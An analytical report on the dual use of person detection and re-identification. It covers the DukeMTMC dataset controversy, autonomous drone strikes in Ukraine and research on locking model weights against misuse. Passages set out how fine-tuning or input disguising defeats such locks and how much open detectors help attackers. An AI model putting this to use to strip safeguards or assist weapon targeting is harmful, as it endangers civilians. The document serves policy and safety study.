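Researchers at Duke University released their recordings with no such restrictions. On one day in March 2014, they used eight cameras to film students walking between classes, recording 85 minutes on each. The dataset, published in 2016 as DukeMTMC (for "multi-target, multi-camera"), has more than two million frames showing about 2,000 people. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work, as The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports.

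The university's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space, with the data available only on request. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist responsible, took the blame in The Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that there were posters at every entrance to the area with instructions for having one's data erased, and that nobody asked. That is weak evidence of consent, because people hurrying to class may not have read a poster, and those who did could not have known who would later download the video.

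Tomasi also wrote that his group was "uninterested in determining personal identity from images" and wanted to analyse how objects move. This may well be true, but it made little difference, because software has to recognise a target again to follow it from one camera to the next. The recordings therefore suited re-identification from the start. Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, notes that a 2017 follow-up by the dataset's creators mentioned surveillance and security applications.

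Harvey, an artist and researcher, and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced who had used the data. They verified about 300 citations, including 143 from China and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk, which The New York Times had named as suppliers of facial recognition to Chinese police, and two military academies. Western users included Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security. A citation shows that a group tested a method on the data, so companies selling surveillance found it useful for the same research as everyone else. It doesn't show that anything trained on the data went into a police camera.

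Duke took the website down in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on the dataset. A university spokesman gave the date as 25 April, while *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives 2 June. By then, other researchers had built new datasets from the footage, such as *DukeMTMC4ReID*. Harvey lists several more, including one that used Tomasi's recordings for recognising faces at low resolution, although Tomasi himself had never worked on facial recognition.

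Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, traced the data's continued use through such derivatives. Covering the Princeton work in 2020, Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reported that at least 135 papers had used the data since its withdrawal. That year, ethics reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, objected to a paper that its referees otherwise liked, because many students probably did not know they were being filmed and had little power to refuse.

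Researchers were still using the data in November 2026, when *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) reported new results on the re-identification version. At least six other papers did the same that year, including *DPM++*, *Person Re-ID in 2025* and *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026). *ALADIN* (2026) calls the dataset a standard benchmark. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) describes its use as strictly academic, and *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) includes results on it but states that it is not public.

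Habit probably explains much of this. To show that a new method beats older ones, researchers need to test it on the same data. The withdrawal gave the filmed students little protection, and it probably had even less effect on what re-identification can do. MSMT17, another widely used dataset, includes 4,101 people, compared with 1,404 in the Duke version, so a company that couldn't get the Duke data could train on MSMT17 instead.

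### Braking without recognising anyone

Re-identification seems the easiest of the four capabilities to separate, because a car has to stop for a pedestrian whoever they are. A carmaker can leave the embedding network out of a braking system and lose almost nothing. The American braking tests use mannequins, so they don't test whether a car can recognise individuals.

Leaving out re-identification also protects people from the carmaker and from anyone who can demand its data. Cars with cameras pass thousands of people a day. If a fleet stored an embedding of each person, someone with the data could find out where a particular woman had been that week. They could not do this if the fleet stored only bounding boxes and deleted the video.

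But if a carmaker leaves out re-identification, others can still add it. *HiHR* and the improved entry for the long-distance contest both start from CLIP, a general-purpose model that links pictures with words and is free to download. The contest entry leaves most of CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a small part on pictures of people. Someone who wants to hunt an individual can combine such a model with the car's detector.

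### Uses that need the same person

A robot that guides a blind traveller through a station, or carries equipment behind a nurse, has to recognise that person again after a crowd has come between them. Detection and frame-to-frame tracking are not enough for this. But the robot needs far less than a surveillance system does, and it never has to build a gallery of passers-by. It can store the embedding of one person, compare everyone nearby with it, output only "match" or "no match", and delete the embedding at the end of the trip.

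The owner could still enrol somebody who has not agreed, and the robot would then follow her. The maker could require the person to press a button on the robot first, or to carry a radio tag, as early follow-me drones required. Such limits matter because the hardware can do more than follow a willing user. *Walking Further* (2026) used a mobile robot with a camera and a laser scanner to record 101 people at 10 to 50 metres, with the aim of recognising them by their gait.

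Searches for a known missing person are harder to separate from targeting. On an empty mountainside, detection is usually enough, because almost anyone the drone finds is worth checking. But if a man with dementia has left his home in a city, the police need to know which of 50,000 passers-by he is. They would search with his picture, using the same kind of query, gallery and ranking as in a search for a fugitive or a dissident, and only the reason for the search would differ. *AG-VPReID* lists search and rescue among the uses of the technology, but its tests did not include a missing person.

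Some differences between searching for a missing man and tracking a fugitive can still help a designer. The missing man's family can often say what he was wearing, and he is unlikely to change his clothes to avoid the police. A system for missing people could therefore rely on clothing and delete its embeddings after a day, leaving out gait and body shape, which can identify someone across weeks. A fugitive could then avoid recognition by changing his coat, but only if developers deliberately removed the system's ability to recognise people in different clothes, since *AG-VPReID*'s method still found most people after they had changed. Police could also compare live video with the missing man alone and discard the data on everyone else. However, they often need to know where he was three hours ago, which requires stored video or embeddings of everyone who passed. The operator can then search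 those records for anybody, unless the law on biometric identification or the system's access controls prevent it.

Ordinary trackers also use re-identification, to resume a pedestrian's track after a van briefly hides her. This helps braking only a little, because a tracker without it can start a new track and measure her speed again within a few frames. It matters more in crowds, where labels get swapped when people cross. FarSight's tracker stores patches of each person's appearance to correct these swaps. *UAV-ReID* (2021), which is about recognising drones rather than people, treats matching across a short gap in one video, where size and appearance have changed only a little, as a distinct task.

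However, short-term and long-term matching can use the same embedding. Short-term matching is harmless because the tracker soon deletes the embeddings, and the maker sets how soon in the surrounding software. A car could delete each embedding ten seconds after the person leaves the picture. It could also keep them, since they need little storage. An embedding of 768 numbers, the size that CLIP's smaller version produces, takes up about three kilobytes. If a thousand cameras each recorded 10,000 people a day, one day's embeddings would take up about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

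## What stands between a person detector and a weapon

Detectors, trackers and re-identification models are software and cannot hurt anyone until somebody attaches them to a machine. A weapon that attacks people without a pilot needs at least five other things. How much an open (publicly downloadable) detector helps an attacker depends on how hard those other things are to obtain.

### The other five functions

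| Function | What it has to do | What a person detector contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Carry everything else and stay under control | Nothing |
| Navigation | Reach the right area, avoid obstacles, then reach the target | Nothing on the way, but a person's position once one is in view |
| Decision rule | Settle which people or objects to attack, if any | Boxes to choose from, but no evidence about who is a lawful target |
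| Payload | Cause harm on arrival | Nothing |
| Reliability under jamming | Keep working when the enemy cuts the radio link | A partial substitute for the pilot's eyes |

Jamming matters because pilots steer most attack drones in Ukraine by radio, using video sent back from the drone. A jammer floods the radio frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video and the controls, and the drone often crashes. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the signals instead. Others carry software that finishes the flight without the pilot.

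As long as the link to the drone works, the pilot can recognise people by eye and doesn't need a detector. This is still usual. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), based on 18 months of visits to Ukrainian units and manufacturers, reports that drones under full human control cause most battlefield wounds.

### Hours for two engineers, months for a reporter

In March 2024 the engineer Luis Wenus posted a video on X showing a small commercial drone chasing people. According to Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* (2024), he and another engineer, Robert Lukoszko, had set it up to find people using an object-detection model and fly towards them at full speed. They also added facial recognition, which worked at up to 10 metres. Wenus wrote that it "literally took just a few hours to build".

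The evidence is thin, consisting of Wenus's own account and his video. The drone carried no explosive, and Wenus said he would not publish the code, although he calls himself an "open source absolutist". But the claim is easy to believe, because the drone could already fly and the model could already find people, so the two engineers only had to connect them. Consumer drones had been following people by camera since 2016. The demonstration shows that recognition is a small obstacle for engineers who start with a working drone, but not that the drone could have carried a payload, coped with jamming or picked out one person in a crowd.

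In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the freelance journalist Matt Smith describes trying to build an autonomous drone with the help of AI chatbots, using chalk in place of a weapon. He got software to recognise and track a type of moving target in one day. He does not say whether the target was a person.

Building the drone itself took months, even with several hired specialists, and it flipped over in early attempts to take off. On its autonomous flight in July 2026, it followed its programmed route, but the software did not handle altitude, and the drone fell to the ground a few feet from where it had started. Because the route was fixed, the flight did not test whether the recognition software worked in the air.

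Recognition took Smith one day out of several months, which suggests it was only one or two per cent of the job. That figure is rough, because he lost a month waiting for a kit that never arrived, and an experienced builder would have finished sooner. But Wenus also spent only a few hours on recognition. Most of the difference between the two projects lies in the vehicle and its navigation, which Wenus and Lukoszko got with the drone they bought.

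### When a pilot picks the target

The war in Ukraine provides stronger evidence, because people there use these systems against an enemy trying to stop them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80% with it.

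If each attempt is independent, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate. That gives 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones, which fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. But CSIS also says success becomes three to four times as likely, while its percentages imply 3.5 to 8 times. The numbers look like rounded estimates from users and makers rather than results of a controlled trial. Ukrainian forces expect these strikes to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

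CSIS attributes the increase to navigation. A person still chooses the target, and the software flies the last stretch, so the strike no longer depends on a radio link or the pilot's skill. Soldiers can learn to use such systems in as little as half an hour and at most a day.

The New York Times watched a trial of one of these products, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a cursor over a black SUV and took his hands off the controls, and the drone dived at the car by itself until he intervened. When he turned the drone around, the cursor briefly marked the van he was sitting in as a possible target. The pilot had recognised the SUV himself, so software like this probably has little need for a "person" class. Most of the gain that CSIS reports would probably have occurred even if nobody had ever published a person detector.

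The newspaper also describes a strike on abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jamming had stopped two piloted drones. The third was a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its pilot selected a building and handed over control, and the drone hit an outside wall after losing its link to him. Nobody knows whether the strike hurt anyone. According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet claims that over 70% of Bumblebee attacks are direct hits. That rate is close to CSIS's figure, but the claim comes from the seller.

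Skydio's experience shows that good recognition is not enough to make a drone work in war. The company had worked on visual tracking since 2014, but its X2 drones performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. CSIS reports that the X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so Russian jamming cut its range and broke its links. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company has since shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance.

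### The doubts of mid-2025

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025), published three months after the CSIS study, gave a much less favourable assessment. It found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the small drones used at the front. These drones had trouble with moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones, which need no recognition software because the pilot keeps the video feed throughout the flight.

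CSIS reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, twice the distance at which this manufacturer's cameras failed. Different cameras and targets may explain the gap, but CSIS also relied partly on companies that sell recognition software.

The finding about scale is now out of date. In December 2025, The New York Times reported that both countries used drones with autonomous features in combat every day. Ukraine had set out to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules to Ukrainian units. The range at which NORDA's module could finish an attack grew from 400 metres to 2,000. In the trial with the SUV, it also repeatedly caught a moving target, though in daylight, at low speed and with no other traffic.

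Other doubts have held up better. Soldiers and technicians told the newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. No publicly known drone automated every step of a mission. In August 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that full autonomy in Ukraine was unreliable and not often used.

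Most of the recorded successes also involve objects. NORDA's list of early hits included artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank. Another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, trained software to find a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot. These results are weak evidence of how well a weapon could find people.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation that The New York Times published that August. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks was to choose the final target.

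According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall before reaching a tank, and exploded near people sheltering below.

Several kinds of evidence support the claim that software chose the target. Ukrainian air defence officials said that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. Investigators examined computing modules from this attack and from intact test drones, and found terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia, an American chipmaker, confirmed from photographs that the hardware was one of its products, which it says it does not sell in Russia. The hardware alone would prove little, because civilian robots also use this general-purpose computer. The code is much better evidence, although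 it comes from investigators on one side of the war.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. However, people chose the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. The strike is also not evidence that a weapon can find people, because the victims died as a result of a navigation failure and the drone would have needed no person detector to kill them.

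A person detector might have been a useful safeguard here. A drone that detects only propane tanks cannot detect people standing next to one. With a person detector and a rule to turn away when people were close, the drone might have spared bystanders at its intended target, though the rule would not have helped once the drone hit the wall. There is no sign that its makers wanted such a rule.

### Evidence about people

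Software has more trouble recognizing people than vehicles, partly because people are smaller. At 500 metres, the 4K camera described earlier gives about 5.5 pixels per metre, so a seven-metre vehicle is about 38 pixels long and a standing person is about 9 pixels high. At one kilometre, the vehicle is about 19 pixels long and the person about 5 pixels high. A zoom lens would increase these numbers, but manufacturers' quoted recognition ranges probably apply better to tanks than to soldiers.

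Some companies say their products recognise soldiers. According to its pamphlet, the Bumblebee highlights foot soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot spots them. CSIS describes a kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR that recognises infantry as well as tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars. ZIR trained its software on open data, so this is the clearest link between public resources and a weapon that recognises people. Even with the recognition software finished, fitting the kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The company's description does not include accuracy figures for infantry.

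In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. These drones can attack without a link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that one had killed anyone while acting alone. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made a more explicit claim to New Scientist about a test that he said had taken place about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video.

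Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) presents the killings as fact in its headline, but the evidence for them is limited. People later flew piloted drones over the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* notes that he was not at the test, which a Ukrainian military unit carried out.

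What happened between the launch and that later flight can only be inferred. The soldiers may have died because the software recognised them as people, or because they were in or beside a truck that it attacked. Another weapon may also have killed them, since this was an active part of the front. Even if one drone hit each victim and another hit the truck, about seven of the ten drones remain unaccounted for.

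Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He also works in the industry that sells such drones. But a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so the lack of records does not show that the account is false. The test seems plausible, but there is too little evidence to say that the drones recognised people.

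If the account is accurate, the decision rule was simple. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they found in the area. The unit had in effect chosen the area, and the software only had to find something there to hit, without distinguishing a fighter from a medic or a surrendering man.

Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions kept the army from using the system more widely. According to dev.ua, Ukraine reportedly bars AI from the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. In 2023, Ukrainian drones were reported to be attacking vehicles on their own, but not infantry. An academic who discussed the 2024 test with New Scientist concluded instead that it must have shown that drones work better with a human involved. Either or both explanations could be true, and there is no way to tell without the test's results.

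### Training on combat footage

A general-purpose detector is trained on everyday photographs, which include very few soldiers in camouflage or tanks under nets. Armies can fill this gap with their own recordings. According to CSIS, Ukrainian volunteers began doing so in 2022, labelling images from fixed roadside cameras to train models that recognised Russian military vehicles. The volunteers later became the defence ministry's Avengers team. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, fewer vehicles passed the cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which the same vehicles appear smaller and from different angles.

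Labelling this footage took so much work that the ministry needed help from outside volunteers and companies. The team wrote common labelling rules and built what it calls a "universal military data set", from which developers can select recordings that match a drone's camera and usual flying height. It also keeps a separate test set, including tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets, that shares no content with the training data. This avoids the overlap that inflates some scores for rescue and violence detection. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

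The ministry keeps the recordings inside its protected system, where approved companies train their models using only the part of the data they need. An army that wants to keep its advantage has therefore adopted gated access, which some researchers propose for safety. By June 2026, more than 100 companies had access to Ukrainian combat footage through a government platform, according to a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced. That footage shows aerial targets and helps train AI to hunt enemy drones, so it is not evidence about recognising people either.

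Ukrainian manufacturers also encrypt the software on their drones. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much harder to reproduce. The Russian modules from the Zaporizhzhia investigation had no encryption, so investigators could read the code.

Open detectors are still useful to an army that has its own combat footage, though they matter less. CSIS finds that Ukrainian engineers increasingly use open-source software and existing vision models because these save time and money, especially on drones that the army expects to lose. A developer can start with a model that already finds people and vehicles and train it further on a small set of combat images. Without the open model, Ukraine could probably have trained its own, but more slowly and at greater cost. A group without an army's recordings might be able to use footage from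 social media, which CSIS lists among the sources that Ukrainian companies use.

### Who gains most from an open detector

An open detector removes most of the work of recognising people in good conditions, but very little of the other work needed to build a weapon. How much it helps an attacker depends on what they already have. As an invented example, suppose recognition works 50% of the time without a good open detector and 90% of the time with one, and an attack succeeds only if recognition and all the other functions work.

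| Attacker | Other functions all work | Success without the detector | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice building a drone | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Skilled group with a working drone | 80% | 40% | 72% |

The same file adds 4 percentage points to the novice's chance of success and 32 to the skilled group's. Smith is closer to the novice, and Wenus and Lukoszko are closer to the skilled group, although they had no payload and faced no jamming. An army would also count as skilled, but it would have a higher chance of success without an open detector because it can train its own model. So the group that gains most is probably one with skilled engineers and working drones but no labelled footage. Publishing one more open detector would add little even for that group while equally good ones remain online.

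The table also applies only to an attacker without a pilot. A group with one pilot, one drone and no jamming can already attack a person it can see on the screen, and a detector would hardly improve its chances. Recognition software becomes valuable when jamming cuts the link, or when the group has more drones than pilots. In the second case, the number of people willing and able to take part no longer limits how many drones can attack at once. The other functions still limit it. Copying the weights 100 times costs almost nothing, but sending 100 drones still requires 100 vehicles and 100 payloads.

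## Technical attempts to keep the safety use and remove the other

Anyone can copy a model's weights almost for free, so a safeguard built into the weights would be copied with them. Since at least 2021, researchers have tried to build models that work for a permitted use and fail for a forbidden one, mostly for simpler tasks than finding people.

### What the weights would have to do

Let P stand for the permitted images, such as street scenes through a windscreen, and F for the forbidden ones, such as people seen from a drone. A(w, P) is the accuracy of weights w on the permitted images, w₀ is the ordinary model and w is the protected one. Separation in the model then requires three things:

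1. A(w, P) ≥ A(w₀, P) − ε. Accuracy on permitted images falls by a small amount ε at most.
2. A(w, F) ≤ τ. Accuracy on forbidden images stays below τ, the level at which the model becomes useful to an attacker.
3. A(φ(w), F) ≤ τ for every fine-tuning procedure φ that the attacker can afford.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks.

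An attacker with enough data and computing power can always get round the third condition by training a model from scratch. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, therefore measure how much a released model saves the attacker. With a fixed number of training examples,

saving = best accuracy from the released model − best accuracy from random weights.

They define a second saving in the same way, for the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy. If both savings are zero or negative, the attacker has no reason to download the model.

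The first two conditions conflict when the same image could come from either use. If a share s of the forbidden images look just like permitted ones, a model with accuracy a on permitted images will get at least s × a of the forbidden ones right. With s = 0.3 and a = 0.9, that is at least 27%, whatever the training method. An attacker can also increase s by flying lower, and general-purpose weights worked well at lower heights in Venkat and Anjali's flights. For a rescue drone and an attack drone at the same height, s is already close to 1.

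### Training a model to fail

Ordinary training reduces the model's loss, a measure of its mistakes. Non-transferable learning also rewards mistakes on forbidden images. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, give the general form as

total loss = loss on permitted images − λ × loss on forbidden images,

where λ sets how much the failures count. Take λ = 0.5 and two candidate models. One has losses of 0.2 on permitted and 0.3 on forbidden images, for a total of 0.05. The other has losses of 0.25 and 2.0, for a total of −0.75. Training prefers the second, which is slightly worse at its job and much worse at the forbidden one.

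Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), with partial funding from the US Office of Naval Research, which had also supported YOLO. They capped the second term so that it could not dominate the first, and pushed apart the model's internal features for the two kinds of image. In one test, the permitted images were a standard set of handwritten digits and the forbidden ones were digits scanned from envelopes. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 14.5% on the envelope digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and from 98.9% to 97.9% on the permitted digits.

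The loss of one percentage point of accuracy nearly doubles the errors, from 11 to 21 in every thousand images. A carmaker would have to weigh those extra errors against whatever the lock achieves. Wang and colleagues left object detection and tracking to future work.

### Simulating the attacker

Non-transferable learning does not train the model to resist fine-tuning by an attacker. Henderson and colleagues tried to solve this with "self-destructing" models. One misuse they had in mind was adapting an object-recognition model to make commercial drones attack chosen targets. In each round of training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for the harmful task. The developer's software then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have made the copy worse at that task, while keeping performance on the permitted task.

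One experiment, in a setting far removed from drones, tried to let a small language model recognise people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to recognise their gender. After the block was applied, fine-tuning the model to recognise gender worked no better than starting from random weights. The test required replacing every pronoun with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model learned to recognise gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Such a block cannot make a task harder than it is when training from scratch, and anyone can download large sets of pictures with the people already marked.

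Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to images in *SOPHON* and varied the simulated attacker's settings. They started with a model trained on ten easy categories of photograph and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the training pictures, with the saving calculated as above.

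| Starting point | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Saving for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 62.7% | 0 |
| Ordinary model | 84.8% | 22.1 points |
| Non-transferable model | 84.4% | 21.7 points |
| SOPHON model | 15.2% | −47.5 points |

Non-transferable learning gave almost no protection here, while SOPHON exceeded the goal. But Deng and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning for 30 more passes with other common training algorithms, and two of these raised the SOPHON model's accuracy on the restricted task to 79% and 76%. A persistent attacker therefore did 10 to 13 percentage points better than by training from scratch, with about ten times the effort. The protection also reduced accuracy on the permitted photographs from 99.6% to 96.2%, making errors more than nine times as frequent.

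### A split between civilian and military pictures

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing a civilian and military split in *Probe-Me-Not*. They protected an encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into an embedding. Some companies sell access to encoders, and customers send in pictures and use the embeddings they receive to train their own small classifiers. The researchers wanted to give customers useful embeddings of everyday pictures but useless ones of military vehicles.

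The EncoderLock method finds the few weights that matter most for the forbidden pictures and changes only those. It has three versions, depending on what the developer knows about the forbidden use.

| What the developer has | Accuracy on everyday pictures | Accuracy on military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.6% | 60.6% |
| Labelled pictures of military vehicles | 94.2% | 11.5% |
| The same pictures without labels | 93.4% | 18.3% |
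| A description, from which AI generates pictures | 92.9% | 23.7% |

Telling ordinary cars and buses apart became only slightly harder, while telling guns apart became much harder. Ding and colleagues found that the part of a tank picture that most influenced the encoder was the gun barrel before the lock was applied and the tracks afterwards. The lock worked partly because a tank's gun is a visible sign of its purpose. A person seen from above may show no such sign, and a detector that ignored rifles would still find the people holding them.

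EncoderLock was also weaker when the permitted and forbidden pictures were similar. With two sets of coloured digits, the version without labels lowered accuracy on the forbidden set only from 97% to 94%. Pictures of pedestrians and soldiers probably resemble each other more like the two sets of digits do than like pictures of dogs and tanks do. The tests assumed that customers could not change the encoder's weights, so they do not show what would happen after an open release. One of the encoders was a public model from Facebook, and anyone can still download the unlocked original.

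### Results that undo the protection

Hong and colleagues compared five methods under the same conditions. They used each method to train a model to work on one of two sets of small pictures and fail on the other, then attacked the model with a tenth of the training data. An ordinary model scored 65.7% on the forbidden set without fine-tuning. The table gives the protected models' accuracy on that set, with the third column showing results for the best of four attacks and the fourth showing results for a specially designed attack.

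| Method | As released | Fine-tuned on forbidden pictures | Fine-tuned on permitted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, the original method | 9.9% | 37.8% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% | 61.0% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 60.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 60.6% |

The results in the last column are more worrying for developers because the attacker needed no forbidden pictures. *CUTI-domain* resisted the first kind of attack well but failed against the second. On harder datasets, the methods also damaged the permitted use. On one that mixes photographs, sketches and paintings, the original method reduced accuracy on permitted pictures from 45.6% to 7.6%. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (2025) presents an attack that disguises the forbidden pictures without changing the model's weights.

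Newer methods try to make harmful fine-tuning slow. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) uses the condition number κ, the ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature of the loss. If κ is large, the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, and training creeps along the bottom. For simple, bowl-shaped losses, the remaining error after t training steps is at most

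(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the starting error.

After 100 steps, that limit is 0.003% of the starting error when κ is 10, and 90% when κ is 1,000. But Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this is only an upper limit on the error, so training can go much faster than the formula suggests. Their method also makes the loss nearly flat around the released weights, so the first steps of harmful training achieve little. They report good resistance in language models.

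Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, go further and try to make all unauthorised fine-tuning work badly. They concentrate what the model learns in a subset of its weights and keep secret which weights these are. The developer doesn't have to predict the harmful task, but a mountain rescue team could no longer adapt the model to its own photographs unless the developer told it which weights these were. The developer would then have to decide whom to trust, as with gated access.

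In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested four earlier methods, including the condition-number one, against attackers who differed from the simulated one in their training data, settings or starting weights. They scored protection as the percentage by which a protected model performs worse than an ordinary one after both are fine-tuned. One method, meant to stop image generators from copying several painters' styles, scored 20.8 on average against the simulated attacker. After one setting was changed, it scored −5.3, meaning that the protected model learned the styles better than the ordinary one. Preparing for several variations did not fix the problem.

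On some tasks, the condition-number method gave little protection even when the attacker did nothing to get round it. A protected model learned to recognise dishes of food with 45.5% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for an unprotected one. The method held up better on a set of vehicle photographs, where it still scored about 27 after the attacker subtly altered the training pictures to get round it. Li and colleagues did not test the two methods from 2026, which may hold up better. Earlier methods give reason for doubt, since SOPHON also looked strong until its own developers fine-tuned it for longer.

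None of these experiments used a person detector. *Patronus* (2025), which concerns image generators, notes that research on resisting fine-tuning has concentrated on simple classification. A detector also has to locate each object, and a defense that blocks classification would not necessarily make the bounding boxes less accurate. Developers also rarely report testing harmful fine-tuning on the models they release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

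### Systems that output less

A maker can leave the detector unchanged and restrict what the product outputs. A press needs only a stop signal, and a ventilation system needs only a count of the people in a room, so neither has to send anyone's position outside the device. The detector can still use full-resolution pictures and precise boxes internally, so the press loses no safety performance, whereas a car does if its maker damages the detector's weights.

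The output must carry little information, however. An embedding contains no picture and no box, but in Ding and colleagues' work, customers could train a model on an unprotected encoder's embeddings to recognise military vehicles. A count is safer, though a change from zero to one still reveals that somebody has come home. The device should also accept pictures only from its own camera, because a customer who could submit any part of any picture could use the counts to locate the people in it.

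Some safety uses need more than a reduced output. A rescue team needs to know where a person is in a forest, not just that someone is there. A self-driving car's planning software needs the position and speed of everyone nearby, so the maker can hide this data only from people outside the car. Reduced output also makes independent testing harder. If a sealed machine fails to stop for a person, an inspector cannot tell whether the detector missed the person or the controller failed to respond to the detection, unless the maker provides supervised access to the internal data.

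### Sensors that capture less

A sealed camera records a detailed picture, which a software update or court order could release. A sensor that never captures such a picture avoids this risk.

Some cheap thermal arrays have only 8 by 8 pixels. With a 60-degree field of view, such an array on a ceiling three metres above the floor covers an area about 3.5 metres wide, so each pixel covers a square about 43 centimetres wide and a person fills roughly one pixel. The array can show that somebody is in the room, but not who. From a drone at 100 metres, each pixel would cover a square about 14 metres wide, and a person would fill about a thousandth of it. If the person's surface were 10°C warmer than the ground, the pixel's reading would rise by about a hundredth of a degree. Such a sensor could hardly detect that change, and fine-tuning a model cannot recover information the sensor did not record.

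The same limit makes the array unsuitable for automatic braking. At 25 metres each pixel covers a width of 3.6 metres, about that of a traffic lane, so the image could not show whether a pedestrian was in the road or on the pavement. Indoors, a heated floor or a hot day could also prevent the array from detecting a person.

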